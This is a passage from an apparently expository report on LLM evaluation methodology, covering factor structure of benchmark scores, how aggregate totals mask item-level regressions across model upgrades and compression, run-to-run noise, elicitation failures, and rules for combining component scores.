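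This choice calls for caution. Even the bifactor structure falls well short of 0.95, although that threshold comes from much smaller studies, and it predicts only 0.01 better than independent factors. The poor predictions from correlated factors are also odd. That structure has only nine more parameters than the hierarchy, which is very few for data on about 3,000 models, so the problem may lie in how the researchers computed the scores. Hardy and colleagues add that bifactor models are known to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they do so with language models.

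The researchers also checked whether the benchmark groupings mattered by randomly assigning items to groups of the same sizes and refitting the structures. In their pooled estimates, which run slightly higher than the medians above, the bifactor structure's CFI fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, while a general factor alone scored 0.76. Nearly half of the bifactor structure's advantage over a single factor remained with random groups. Part of the reason may be that each random group still contained a few items from every benchmark, and its factor could pick up what those items shared. Even so, good fit is weak evidence for six distinct benchmark abilities.

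Some of the specific factors were also hard to measure. The general factor had a reliability of 0.85, IFEval's factor 0.68 and MATH's 0.62, while the other four specific factors were between 0.25 and 0.29. More items would raise these figures. The current figures support a general factor and perhaps two specific ones.

The evidence is weaker than the number of models makes it look, because many submissions are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models and so are not independent. Hardy and colleagues accounted for this in their later analyses but not when they compared structures.

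A strong general factor doesn't settle which overall score to use. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models again by their estimate of the general factor, g, and the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. Of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1%, about 90% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%.

### Instruction following and soft reasoning

The most striking evidence of separate abilities comes from how models were tuned. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each factor varied with model size and with the labels attached to a submission, allowing for differences between contributors. One label covered instruction tuning and the use of a chat template, a fixed format that presents each prompt as part of a conversation. Models with this label were 1.82 higher on the instruction-following factor, 1.03 lower on the soft-reasoning factor, and 0.22 lower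 on the general factor.

If an item has a slope of 1 on both the general and the specific factor, and a model without the label would pass it half the time, then a model with the label would pass it with probability σ(1.82 − 0.22), or 83%, if it is an IFEval item and σ(−1.03 − 0.22), or 22%, if it is a MuSR item. The real loss on MuSR is probably smaller, because its factor had low reliability, which suggests that its items have lower slopes.

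The gain in instruction following is much better established than the loss in soft reasoning. Hardy and colleagues give each estimate a reliability, which is the squared effect divided by the sum of the squared effect and its variance between samples of items. The reliability of the gain is 0.99, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 around the estimate of 1.82. The loss has a reliability of 0.47 and a standard deviation of about 1.1, slightly more than the effect. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, about one sample of items in six would show a gain in soft reasoning.

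A second label, for chat models trained with human preferences, had the opposite pattern, with coefficients of -0.84 on instruction following and 0.52 on soft reasoning. A submission can have both labels, and adding their coefficients gives a gain of 0.98 on instruction following and a loss of 0.51 on soft reasoning, about half the trade-off for the first label alone.

Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may slightly impair flexible reasoning. They warn against reading their estimates as causal, because the labels are of unknown quality and the training methods weren't randomly assigned. A low value on the soft-reasoning factor means only that a model did worse on MuSR than its general ability would predict, so its MuSR score could still have risen if its general ability improved enough.

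### How strong the general factor is

Other studies also find that scores rise together, but they disagree about how closely. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 major models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Krakauer also cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that covered 591 models.

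| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

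In Epoch AI's analysis of 39 benchmarks, the share was about half. These figures can all be correct, because the share depends on which models and tests the researchers include.

If newer models score higher on every benchmark, the scores will correlate even if the benchmarks measure separate abilities. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only the deviations from that line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive. Release date therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it.

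Krakauer interprets the first component's decline from 92% to 64% as a sign that developers have begun to specialise, particularly since the first reasoning models. The 64% can't support this because it comes from only four models. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to remove any real correlation, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, it would do so more often. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the last period statistically.

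The earlier fall in the first component's share of the variance, from 92% to 80%, could have happened without specialisation. Suppose four tests each measure the same ability plus independent noise. If the variance across models is 9 for ability and 1 for noise, the tests correlate at 0.9 and the first component captures 92.5% of the variance. Among models closer in ability, with a variance of 2, the same tests correlate at 0.67 and the share falls to 75%. On a similar set of five benchmarks, average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the later models less room to differ.

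*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that general factors extracted from benchmark scores often reflect little more than model size. In a school with children of all ages, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Among children of the same age, most of the correlation disappears. Large models may likewise do better on many tests without having a single general ability.

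Kearns's structured capabilities model therefore includes the language model's size, which influences a set of capabilities. These capabilities influence test scores, with some measurement error. He fitted the structured model to Open LLM Leaderboard results on the separate tasks within BBH. It did better than an ordinary factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on unfamiliar tests more accurately than a method that relates principal components to performance through scaling laws.

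This doesn't show that general ability is an illusion. If making models larger makes them more capable in general, controlling for size removes part of that general ability. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose by 1.05 with each tenfold increase in parameters, with a reliability of 0.97. We'd expect this whether size improves one general ability or many separate ones. Controlling for size makes sense when comparing training methods, but someone choosing between two finished models has no reason to do it. It is also often impossible for the leading models, because their developers don't publish parameter counts. Krakauer found counts for only 13 of his 39 models.

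Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that trains on more of it sees more mathematics and more history, so its scores in both subjects can rise even if the abilities have nothing in common. Developers also train for the same well-known benchmarks. Krakauer notes that human tests have no close equivalent of this feedback between the test and the design of the test-taker.

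Haznitrama and colleagues used widely reported benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models, and each benchmark loaded above 0.76 on a single factor. They regard this as a weakness of current evaluation, because ten tests that measure much the same thing give little more information than a few.

Researchers adapted three tests from neuropsychology for AI models. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes an abstract pattern. In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and is penalized for needless repetition. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the test-taker must infer an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with that average.

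A battery with more tests like Raven's matrices might therefore have a weaker general factor. But with ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this result is only a reason to run the test on more models.

Only 42% of the cells in Krakauer's table contain scores. Old models have no scores on new benchmarks, and new models often have none on old ones. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, and these may not be typical of the 39. The Open LLM Leaderboard has almost no gaps because Hugging Face ran nearly every model on every test, but it leaves out the closed models at the frontier.

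### Groups derived from the scores

Some researchers group tests by how strongly their scores correlate. Krakauer removed the first component from his five-benchmark table and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA formed one pair (0.59), which he calls reasoning, and GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval formed another (0.53), which he calls execution. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, belonged to neither.

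Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. Krakauer concludes that strength in one area comes at the expense of another, but the calculation itself produces an average of this size. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing that component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. If the remaining scores add up to exactly zero and vary equally across the five tests, the average correlation must be −0.25.

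Correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative than the average, but they are not very stable. The correlation between MATH and GPQA was 0.92 among seven models from March 2024 or earlier and 0.13 among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the change to developers beginning to specialise. With so few models, sampling error could also explain much of it.

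He attaches more importance to what he calls the "great rotation", a 6.4-degree shift in the direction of the general factor after DeepSeek V3 was added to the data. This shift was several times larger than most of the others. But the weights before and after it have a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical, so in practice the general factor hardly changed.

The names given to derived groups can also mislead. Hardy and colleagues cite a study by Polo and colleagues in which a factor labelled "general knowledge" mattered eight times as much for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, as for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge.

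### Telling an ability from an answer format

Tests can also form a group mainly because they share an answer format, as Desai and colleagues' results suggest. Researchers can check for this with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. This involves measuring at least two abilities, each with at least two methods, and comparing the correlations between all the tests.

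A battery might test reasoning and knowledge, each with multiple-choice and free-answer questions. The four tests have six pairwise correlations: two between tests of the same ability, two between tests with the same format, and two between tests that share neither. In two invented cases, general ability accounts for 20% of the variation in every test. In the first case, the specific ability accounts for another 40% and the format for 10%. In the second, the specific ability accounts for 10% and the format for 40%.

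| Pair of tests | Ability matters more | Format matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different format | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Different ability, same format | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Different ability, different format | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the groups reflect abilities, the correlations in the top row should be clearly higher than those in the middle row. A battery can't provide this check if all its reasoning tests use free answers and all its knowledge tests use multiple choice. Whether the groups reflect abilities or answer formats, the correlation would be 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7 within each group and 0.2 between groups, so factor analysis would find the same two factors.

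Answer format also complicates the trade-off between instruction following and soft reasoning. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, models have to write out their answers for IFEval and MATH, while the other four benchmarks are multiple choice. The label for instruction tuning and chat templates was associated with gains on the factors for both written benchmarks (1.82 for IFEval and 0.29 for MATH) and losses on those for two multiple-choice benchmarks (1.03 for MuSR and 0.66 for GPQA). BBH and MMLU-Pro barely changed. These differences may partly reflect how chat templates affect different answer formats, rather than a conflict between two abilities. Having models write out their answers to MuSR's questions would help separate these explanations.

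Haznitrama and colleagues show how much the format can matter even when the questions stay the same. They gave models 200 text versions of Raven's matrices, once as multiple choice and once with free answers:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 61% |

Grok 4 Fast led GPT-5 by 15 points in one format and trailed it by 5 in the other. A five-point difference on 200 items could be chance, but the gap shifted by 20 points between formats. Switching from text to images also had large effects. On the box-searching test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text.

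Haznitrama and colleagues tested three abilities, each in text and in images. This design is close to a multitrait-multimethod study, but it includes too few models. They also compared each of their tests with an existing benchmark meant to require the same ability. The correlations were 0.43 for spatial working memory and 0.24 for card sorting, both with ten models, and 0.87 for Raven's matrices, with six. Only the last was statistically significant, and its rough 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.99. The low values may be due to real differences between the paired tests. Haznitrama and colleagues point out that the card sorting test requires repeated changes of rule, while the benchmark paired with it requires only one change of task per item.

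### What would settle the number of abilities

A better study of correlations would use models from many independent developers, released within a few months of each other, with a score for every model on every test. It would measure each proposed ability with several tests in at least two formats. The researchers would choose the groupings beforehand, compare them with shuffled groupings, and check whether a structure fitted to some developers' models predicted the scores of other developers' models. They would also repeat the study on the next generation of models, because evaluators have little use for a factor that disappears within six months.

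Such a study would still not produce one correct number of factors, because researchers can detect ever smaller factors with enough items and models. Hardy and colleagues expect larger samples of items to favour their most complex structure. It would be more useful to count a factor only if it improves predictions on new tasks enough to matter for some decision. By that standard, a general score might be enough to follow the field's progress, while someone choosing a model to carry out detailed instructions might need a second score.

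Researchers also can't use correlations to distinguish a causal general ability from Thomson's overlapping elements. To do that, they would have to change the models. Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a general factor. Training that works only by raising a single general ability should increase their standardised scores in the ratio 3:2:1, whatever the training material. If extra coding practice raised only the coding score, at least one narrower ability would be involved.

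Researchers could take copies of the same base model, train each copy further in a different way, and test them all on the same battery. If every kind of training changed the scores in the same proportions, that would be strong evidence for one ability. If some changed them in different proportions, there would be at least as many abilities that developers can change separately as there were independent patterns. The experiment would also show whether the trade-off that Hardy and colleagues found is real if it included instruction tuning and tested soft reasoning in both answer formats.

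## How a total score hides losses

Even a strong general factor doesn't guarantee that a new system is at least as good as the last on every component, because the factor describes how systems differ from one another. Masking occurs when a total score stays level or rises while some component gets worse. Gains and losses on different items can cancel out, and scores on easy and hard items can move in opposite directions. The mix of items can also change between tests, or a system may complete a broad task in a new way while the skill it used before declines.

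### Counting gains and losses separately

The change in a total score is the share of questions gained minus the share lost, so many combinations of gains and losses produce the same change. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before a round of training and 720 after it. It might have gained 20 questions and lost none. It could also have gained 300 and lost 280, if every question it now gets wrong is one it used to get right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) derives general limits of this kind for a model and its compressed version.

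To find out where a model falls between these extremes, evaluators have to compare its results item by item. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) does this for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Items that change from correct to wrong count as forgetting, and items that change from wrong to correct count as "backward transfer". If the model in the example lost 90 items and gained 110, the 2-point gain hides a loss of 9% of the items.

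Some of those 90 losses may be lucky guesses that the model didn't repeat. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, they estimate the share of items lost by chance as:

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

In the example, the model got 300 questions wrong before training. Random guesses among four options fail three times for every success, so 300 failures imply about 100 lucky guesses. After training, the model gets 28% of questions wrong, so about 28 of those 100 should turn into errors by chance. Subtracting them from the 90 observed losses leaves 62, or 6.2% of the items. The model knew roughly 600 answers before training, so it lost about a tenth of what it knew. The same correction reduces the gains from 11% to 8.2%, and the net gain is still 2 points.

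The correction may well be too small, because it treats luck before training and errors after it as independent. A model that doesn't know an answer before training often doesn't know it afterwards either. Suppose it knew 600 answers, learned 27 more and forgot none. It would guess on the same 373 questions before and after training, and about 70 of them (373 × 1/4 × 3/4) would go from right to wrong by luck. That would leave 20 of the 90 losses to explain.

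Whether the remaining losses matter depends on what the items represent. If they are interchangeable samples of one skill, such as adding two-digit numbers, failing one sum and passing another matters little. Facts are not interchangeable in this way, and Harmon and colleagues point out that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

The distribution of losses across subjects also matters. If the 90 losses and 110 gains are spread evenly over ten subjects of 100 questions each, every subject improves by 2 points. But law could lose 30 questions and gain 2, falling from 70% to 42%, while the other subjects improve enough to produce the same total. A subscore for law would reveal that drop, and a rule that penalises weak components would lower the overall result. Neither would detect the losses when they are spread evenly, because every subject's score rises.

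### Losses by training stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 combinations of model and training method with the models they started from. They used 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into nearly 100 subdomains and then grouped into nine categories, such as culture, logic and mathematics. The losses and gains differed by stage:

| Training | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|
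| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate in most categories | Small |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Similar to instruction tuning, and large in culture | Larger, mainly in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
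| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

These losses are smaller than earlier research on catastrophic forgetting suggests, and larger models generally forgot less. But the total score on a battery with many mathematics questions could rise substantially after instruction tuning while the model's knowledge of culture declined.

The breadth of the training data may explain some of the mixed results in the last row. The OpenThinker models, trained on several domains, had low to moderate losses and moderate gains. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on narrower data, had high losses and few gains. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training did not reliably prevent forgetting. These results come from open-weight models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 generation, so they are only indirect evidence about the leading models of 2026.

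### What happens when a vendor upgrades its model

The best evidence on more recent commercial models comes from *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Between late July and mid-August 2026, Xu and Wu tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (instruction following). Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test corrected for the large number of comparisons.

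| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in total (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row has both reliable gains and reliable losses, as does the direct comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol on all three benchmarks. A company that upgraded whenever the total rose would have accepted GPT-5.5 on all three benchmarks, although the model did reliably worse on at least 5% of the items in each.

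Some of these losses occurred within a single subject. When SuperGPQA's total rose by 2.3 points, accuracy on its 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%, before rising to 74.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. So few questions provide only weak evidence about medicine in general, but a medical user would want to see such a loss before upgrading.

The percentages would probably be lower on an ordinary battery. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which these models pass many items only some of the time, because an item that every model always passes can't show a change. On MMLU-Pro, only 2 of 30 trial items met their criterion.

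Google's models show a similar pattern in a different task, judging whether a document is relevant to a search. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. In the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, this loss rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

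*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several signals that might predict which items a new version will lose, using six benchmarks. The new version's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to answers worked better on harder mathematics and code. Because no signal was best everywhere, users who depend on particular items have to retest them for now.

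### Easy and hard items

Losses can also depend on how difficult the questions are. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used this to explain why scores on some tests stay flat as models get larger and then suddenly jump. They tested 56 models on MMLU and five other tasks, and sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first fell with size and then rose. On easy ones, it rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly offset each other among smaller models, so the total hardly moved until performance on the easy questions began to rise again.

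One of Wu and Lo's hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from". Smaller models assigned an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy" and only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". Wu and Lo think these models overlooked the word "doesn't". A slightly better model may be more confident in the wrong answer because it knows more physics but still misses the negation.

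The grouping may have produced part of this pattern. Wu and Lo measured difficulty by the smaller models' own results, so a question that these models increasingly got wrong was likely to end up in the hard group. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows a strong related effect in old and new versions of small Llama and Qwen models, which were each asked 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Among the questions that the old Llama version rarely got right, the new version did reliably better on 163 and worse on none. Among those the old version nearly always got right, the new one did worse on 105 and better on none. Scores near 0% have little room to fall and scores near 100% have little room to rise, so any update that changed the model's answers would produce some of this effect.

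Evaluators can avoid this problem by taking difficulty ratings from people. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) used such ratings to test 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and questions about cities. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty. A person who saw such a model solve hard problems could reasonably, but wrongly, assume that it would get the easy ones right.

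Accuracy also hid an increase in wrong answers. Early models often gave no usable answer, whereas later ones usually gave a plausible one. In a hypothetical case, correct answers rise from 40% to 60% while non-answers fall from 50% to 5%. Accuracy improves by 20 points, but wrong answers rise from 10% to 35%. A user who acts on every answer could be worse off.

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning, and more recent results don't show the same pattern. Xu and Wu found that scores rose between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.4 points on SuperGPQA's easy questions, 2.7 on the middle ones and only 0.1 on the hard ones. In the latest upgrade alone, the score on easy questions rose by 3.1 points and the score on hard ones fell by 1.0, while the total rose by 1.4. But the benchmark's difficulty labels are a rough guide, since GPT-5.4 did better on the middle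 questions (69.8%) than on the easy ones (64.0%).

*EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark whose results now include Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also found that every model did worse on advanced problems than on easy ones. The gaps ranged from 0.6 to 18.1 points, but only one was statistically significant on the researchers' preferred test. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses exam questions with known human error rates, found that letting models reason for longer changed which items they solved as well as how many. How progress relates to difficulty therefore seems to depend on the model and how it is run, which is a good reason to report scores by difficulty for each new system.

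### A change in the mix of items

A total can rise while every component falls if the second test contains more easy items than the first. In this invented case, the new model is 5 points worse on both kinds of item:

| | Easy items | Hard items | Total on 500 easy, 500 hard | Total on 800 easy, 200 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| New model | 85% | 35% | 60% | 75% |

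If a developer tested the old model on the first mix and the new model on the second, the published total would rise from 65% to 75%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Something similar happens in public data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected results for models before and after compression, many from an archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard. For some pairs, the leaderboard had tested the two versions on entirely different items, which readers could not have noticed from the totals alone.

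This is the easiest kind of masking to prevent. Evaluators can calculate both totals on the items given to both systems, or keep each component's weight fixed when they replace old items. They need the item-level results to check that they did so correctly.

### Another route to the same result

A broad task often allows more than one way to succeed. Suppose a model can solve a problem either by working it out, with probability s, or by recalling or looking up a solution, with probability r. If the two are independent, its chance of success is:

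1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of working a problem out and, independently, a 50% chance of recalling or looking up the answer. Either is enough to succeed, so it succeeds 90% of the time. If the first chance then falls to 40% while the second rises to 90%, success rises to 94%, although the model has lost half its ability to work the problem out. On an unfamiliar problem with nothing to recall or look up, its success rate would fall from 80% to 40%.

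There is good evidence that models use such alternative routes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known mathematics and logic puzzles to make them trivial. Leading models excelled at the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, partly because they had memorised the originals. A score on the original puzzles would therefore overstate how well these models reason.

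*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports a possible example from medicine. On 150 clinical questions, models appeared to rely more on shortcuts when the questions were easy. One model's score for causally grounded reasoning was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Only 23 questions were hard, and the researchers describe the result as exploratory.

Both studies show that a second route can hide a weak skill, but neither followed a skill over time, so they don't show that the skill had declined. To detect a decline, evaluators would have to block the second route for both the old and the new system, for example by changing the details of a familiar problem or removing a search tool. This is a strong reason to keep some narrow tests in a battery even after systems can finish the whole task.

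### Compressed models with unchanged accuracy

Developers often compress a model by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. As evidence that nothing important has changed, they usually show that accuracy is nearly the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes with the original models on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the originals, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

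The gains and losses nearly balance, which is surprising because compression disturbs a model slightly at random, and with four options there are three ways to spoil a correct answer but only one way to fix a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the model's confidence. When a model answers correctly, its first choice usually has a large lead over its second, so a small disturbance rarely changes the answer. Wrong answers tend to have smaller leads, so they change more easily.

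For Llama2-70b, one 4-bit quantization scheme changed 5.0% of the correct answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the model had originally answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would lose 30 of them. About 53 wrong answers would change, and if a third of those became correct, the model would gain 18. The total score would fall by only 1.2 percentage points, even though 48 answers had switched between right and wrong. In practice, slightly more than a third become correct, so the gains offset even more of the losses.

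Changes in a compressed model's answers can matter outside the benchmark. On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade two-turn conversations, compressed models with many changed answers did significantly worse than the originals. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy alone may be enough if the model will be used for tasks that closely resemble the benchmark.

Singh found the same thing across a much larger set of 1,707 comparisons. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different items right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable or released item results for the tasks in question.

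### Random variation between runs

The same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Suppose a model always passes 500 of 1,000 items, always fails 100 and passes each of the other 400 half the time. Its total will be about 700 on every run, but between any two runs about 100 items will go from right to wrong and about 100 from wrong to right. The 90 losses and 110 gains in the earlier example could therefore have come from a model that had not changed.

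*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for checking whether a change in the total could be luck. The test uses only the items whose results changed. If accuracy is the same before and after, each of these items is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. 200 changes would then include at least 110 gains about 9% of the time, so the 2-point improvement in the example might be luck. But the test can't detect losses that gains cancel out. In Singh's case with 34 changes each way, it gives no evidence of a difference.

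Failing to find a difference also does not show that two models are equivalent. Suppose two models have identical true accuracy but their results differ on 20% of items. By Singh's formula, a test needs about 3,090 items to have an 80% chance of confirming that the models are within 2 points of each other, and the example has only 1,000.

Evaluators have to run each item repeatedly to find out which losses are real. A drop from 45 passes in 50 runs to 20 is almost certainly a real loss, but a drop from 27 to 24 probably isn't. When Xu and Wu drew just one answer at random from each model, they saw 175 apparent losses across all the upgrades and benchmarks. Only 87 of these were among the 202 reliable losses found in the full set of runs, so the single draws missed more than half of the reliable losses.

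Cacioli got similar results with the small Llama models. A single run flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of those had not changed reliably over ten runs. It also missed 179 of the 425 items that had changed reliably. Some losses remained after repeated runs. In that upgrade, 11.0% of items improved reliably and 10.3% got worse, while the net gain was 1.6 points. The evidence for the Qwen upgrade is weaker, because randomly relabelling the old and new versions could produce as many losses as Cacioli observed.

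Another check is to measure how much the original system's answers vary between runs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compression, reran the uncompressed model with its inputs in different orders and batches and counted how many answers changed. Losses after compression are evidence of damage only if they exceed that number.

Variation between runs can also be a fault in itself. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on medical assessment work. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on another run. Averaging the runs into one accuracy figure or leaving out the failed runs would hide this.

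### Failures to elicit an ability

Repeated runs can't show whether a model has lost an ability or merely stopped displaying it on the test. A model that always answers in the wrong format will fail all 50 runs. Harmon and colleagues found losses of this kind when they read individual answers. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, and others gave a number when they should have given the letter of an option. The researchers state that their measure of forgetting may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. Likewise, many of the gains from instruction tuning probably came from models making better use of knowledge they already had.

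Evaluators can test how much a result depends on the scoring method by scoring the same answers in more than one way. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that tolerates small differences in format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points but the loose score fell by only 0.04, so nearly all of the apparent decline came from exact formatting. Singh reports a more extreme case, in which changing only the program that extracted a model's final answers raised its GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

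If the loss remains under loose scoring, evaluators can try several prompts, including some with worked examples. If a better prompt removes the loss, the earlier prompts had failed to elicit an ability the model still has. A loss that persists across many prompts, formats and repeated runs is probably a loss of ability, although nobody can try every prompt. The trade-off that Hardy and colleagues found between instruction following and soft reasoning could also reflect either poor elicitation or a loss of ability.

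The difference between losing an ability and failing to show it matters more for some uses of a score than for others. If a company's software reads the model's answers automatically, a consistent formatting error is a real failure, even if the model knows the answer. For someone checking whether a model has a dangerous ability, a falling score is reassuring only if the model has lost the ability. Otherwise, a user with a better prompt might be able to draw it out.

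## How to combine component scores, and when a component can carry its own

An evaluator who has separated real losses from noise still has to decide how much those losses count against the gains. Evaluators usually average the component scores, which is a compensatory rule because a point gained on one component cancels a point lost on another. Other rules allow less compensation or none.

### Four rules on two profiles

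Suppose two systems take a battery with four components. The first scores 0.9 on three and 0.1 on the fourth, and the second scores 0.7 on all four.

| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean (fourth root of the product) | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Pass every component at 0.6 | Fail | Pass |
| Pass every component at 0.8 | Fail | Fail |

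The right way to combine scores depends on how the components occur in use. If a customer sends equal numbers of four kinds of question, both systems answer 70% correctly, and the arithmetic mean is the right summary. If every job requires all four skills and success on each is independent, the first system finishes 7% of jobs and the second finishes 24%. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as these completion rates. The minimum and the pass-every-component rule suit requirements where a high score on one component can't make up for a low score on another, such as adequate service in every language a company has to support.

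The choice of rule also affects how much each improvement raises the combined score. Raising one of the first system's 0.9 scores to 1.0 increases the arithmetic mean by 0.025, as does raising its 0.1 to 0.2. The geometric mean rises by about 0.01 with the first change and 0.10 with the second, and only the second raises the minimum. A developer who wants a higher arithmetic mean can therefore work on whichever component is easiest to improve.

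### Varying how far strengths offset weaknesses

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati avoids choosing a single rule by averaging over a family of them. For component scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far high component scores can offset low ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is 0.30 for the first profile above. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest component score. Fourati calculates the result across the range from p = −1 to p = 1 and uses the average as the score.

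On the ten AGI domains, this lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's 58% is a point above the arithmetic mean of GPT-5's published domain scores, which is 57%.) Much of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero on memory storage. Raising that score alone to 30% would add 3 points to the arithmetic mean but would lift the geometric mean from 16% to around 55%.

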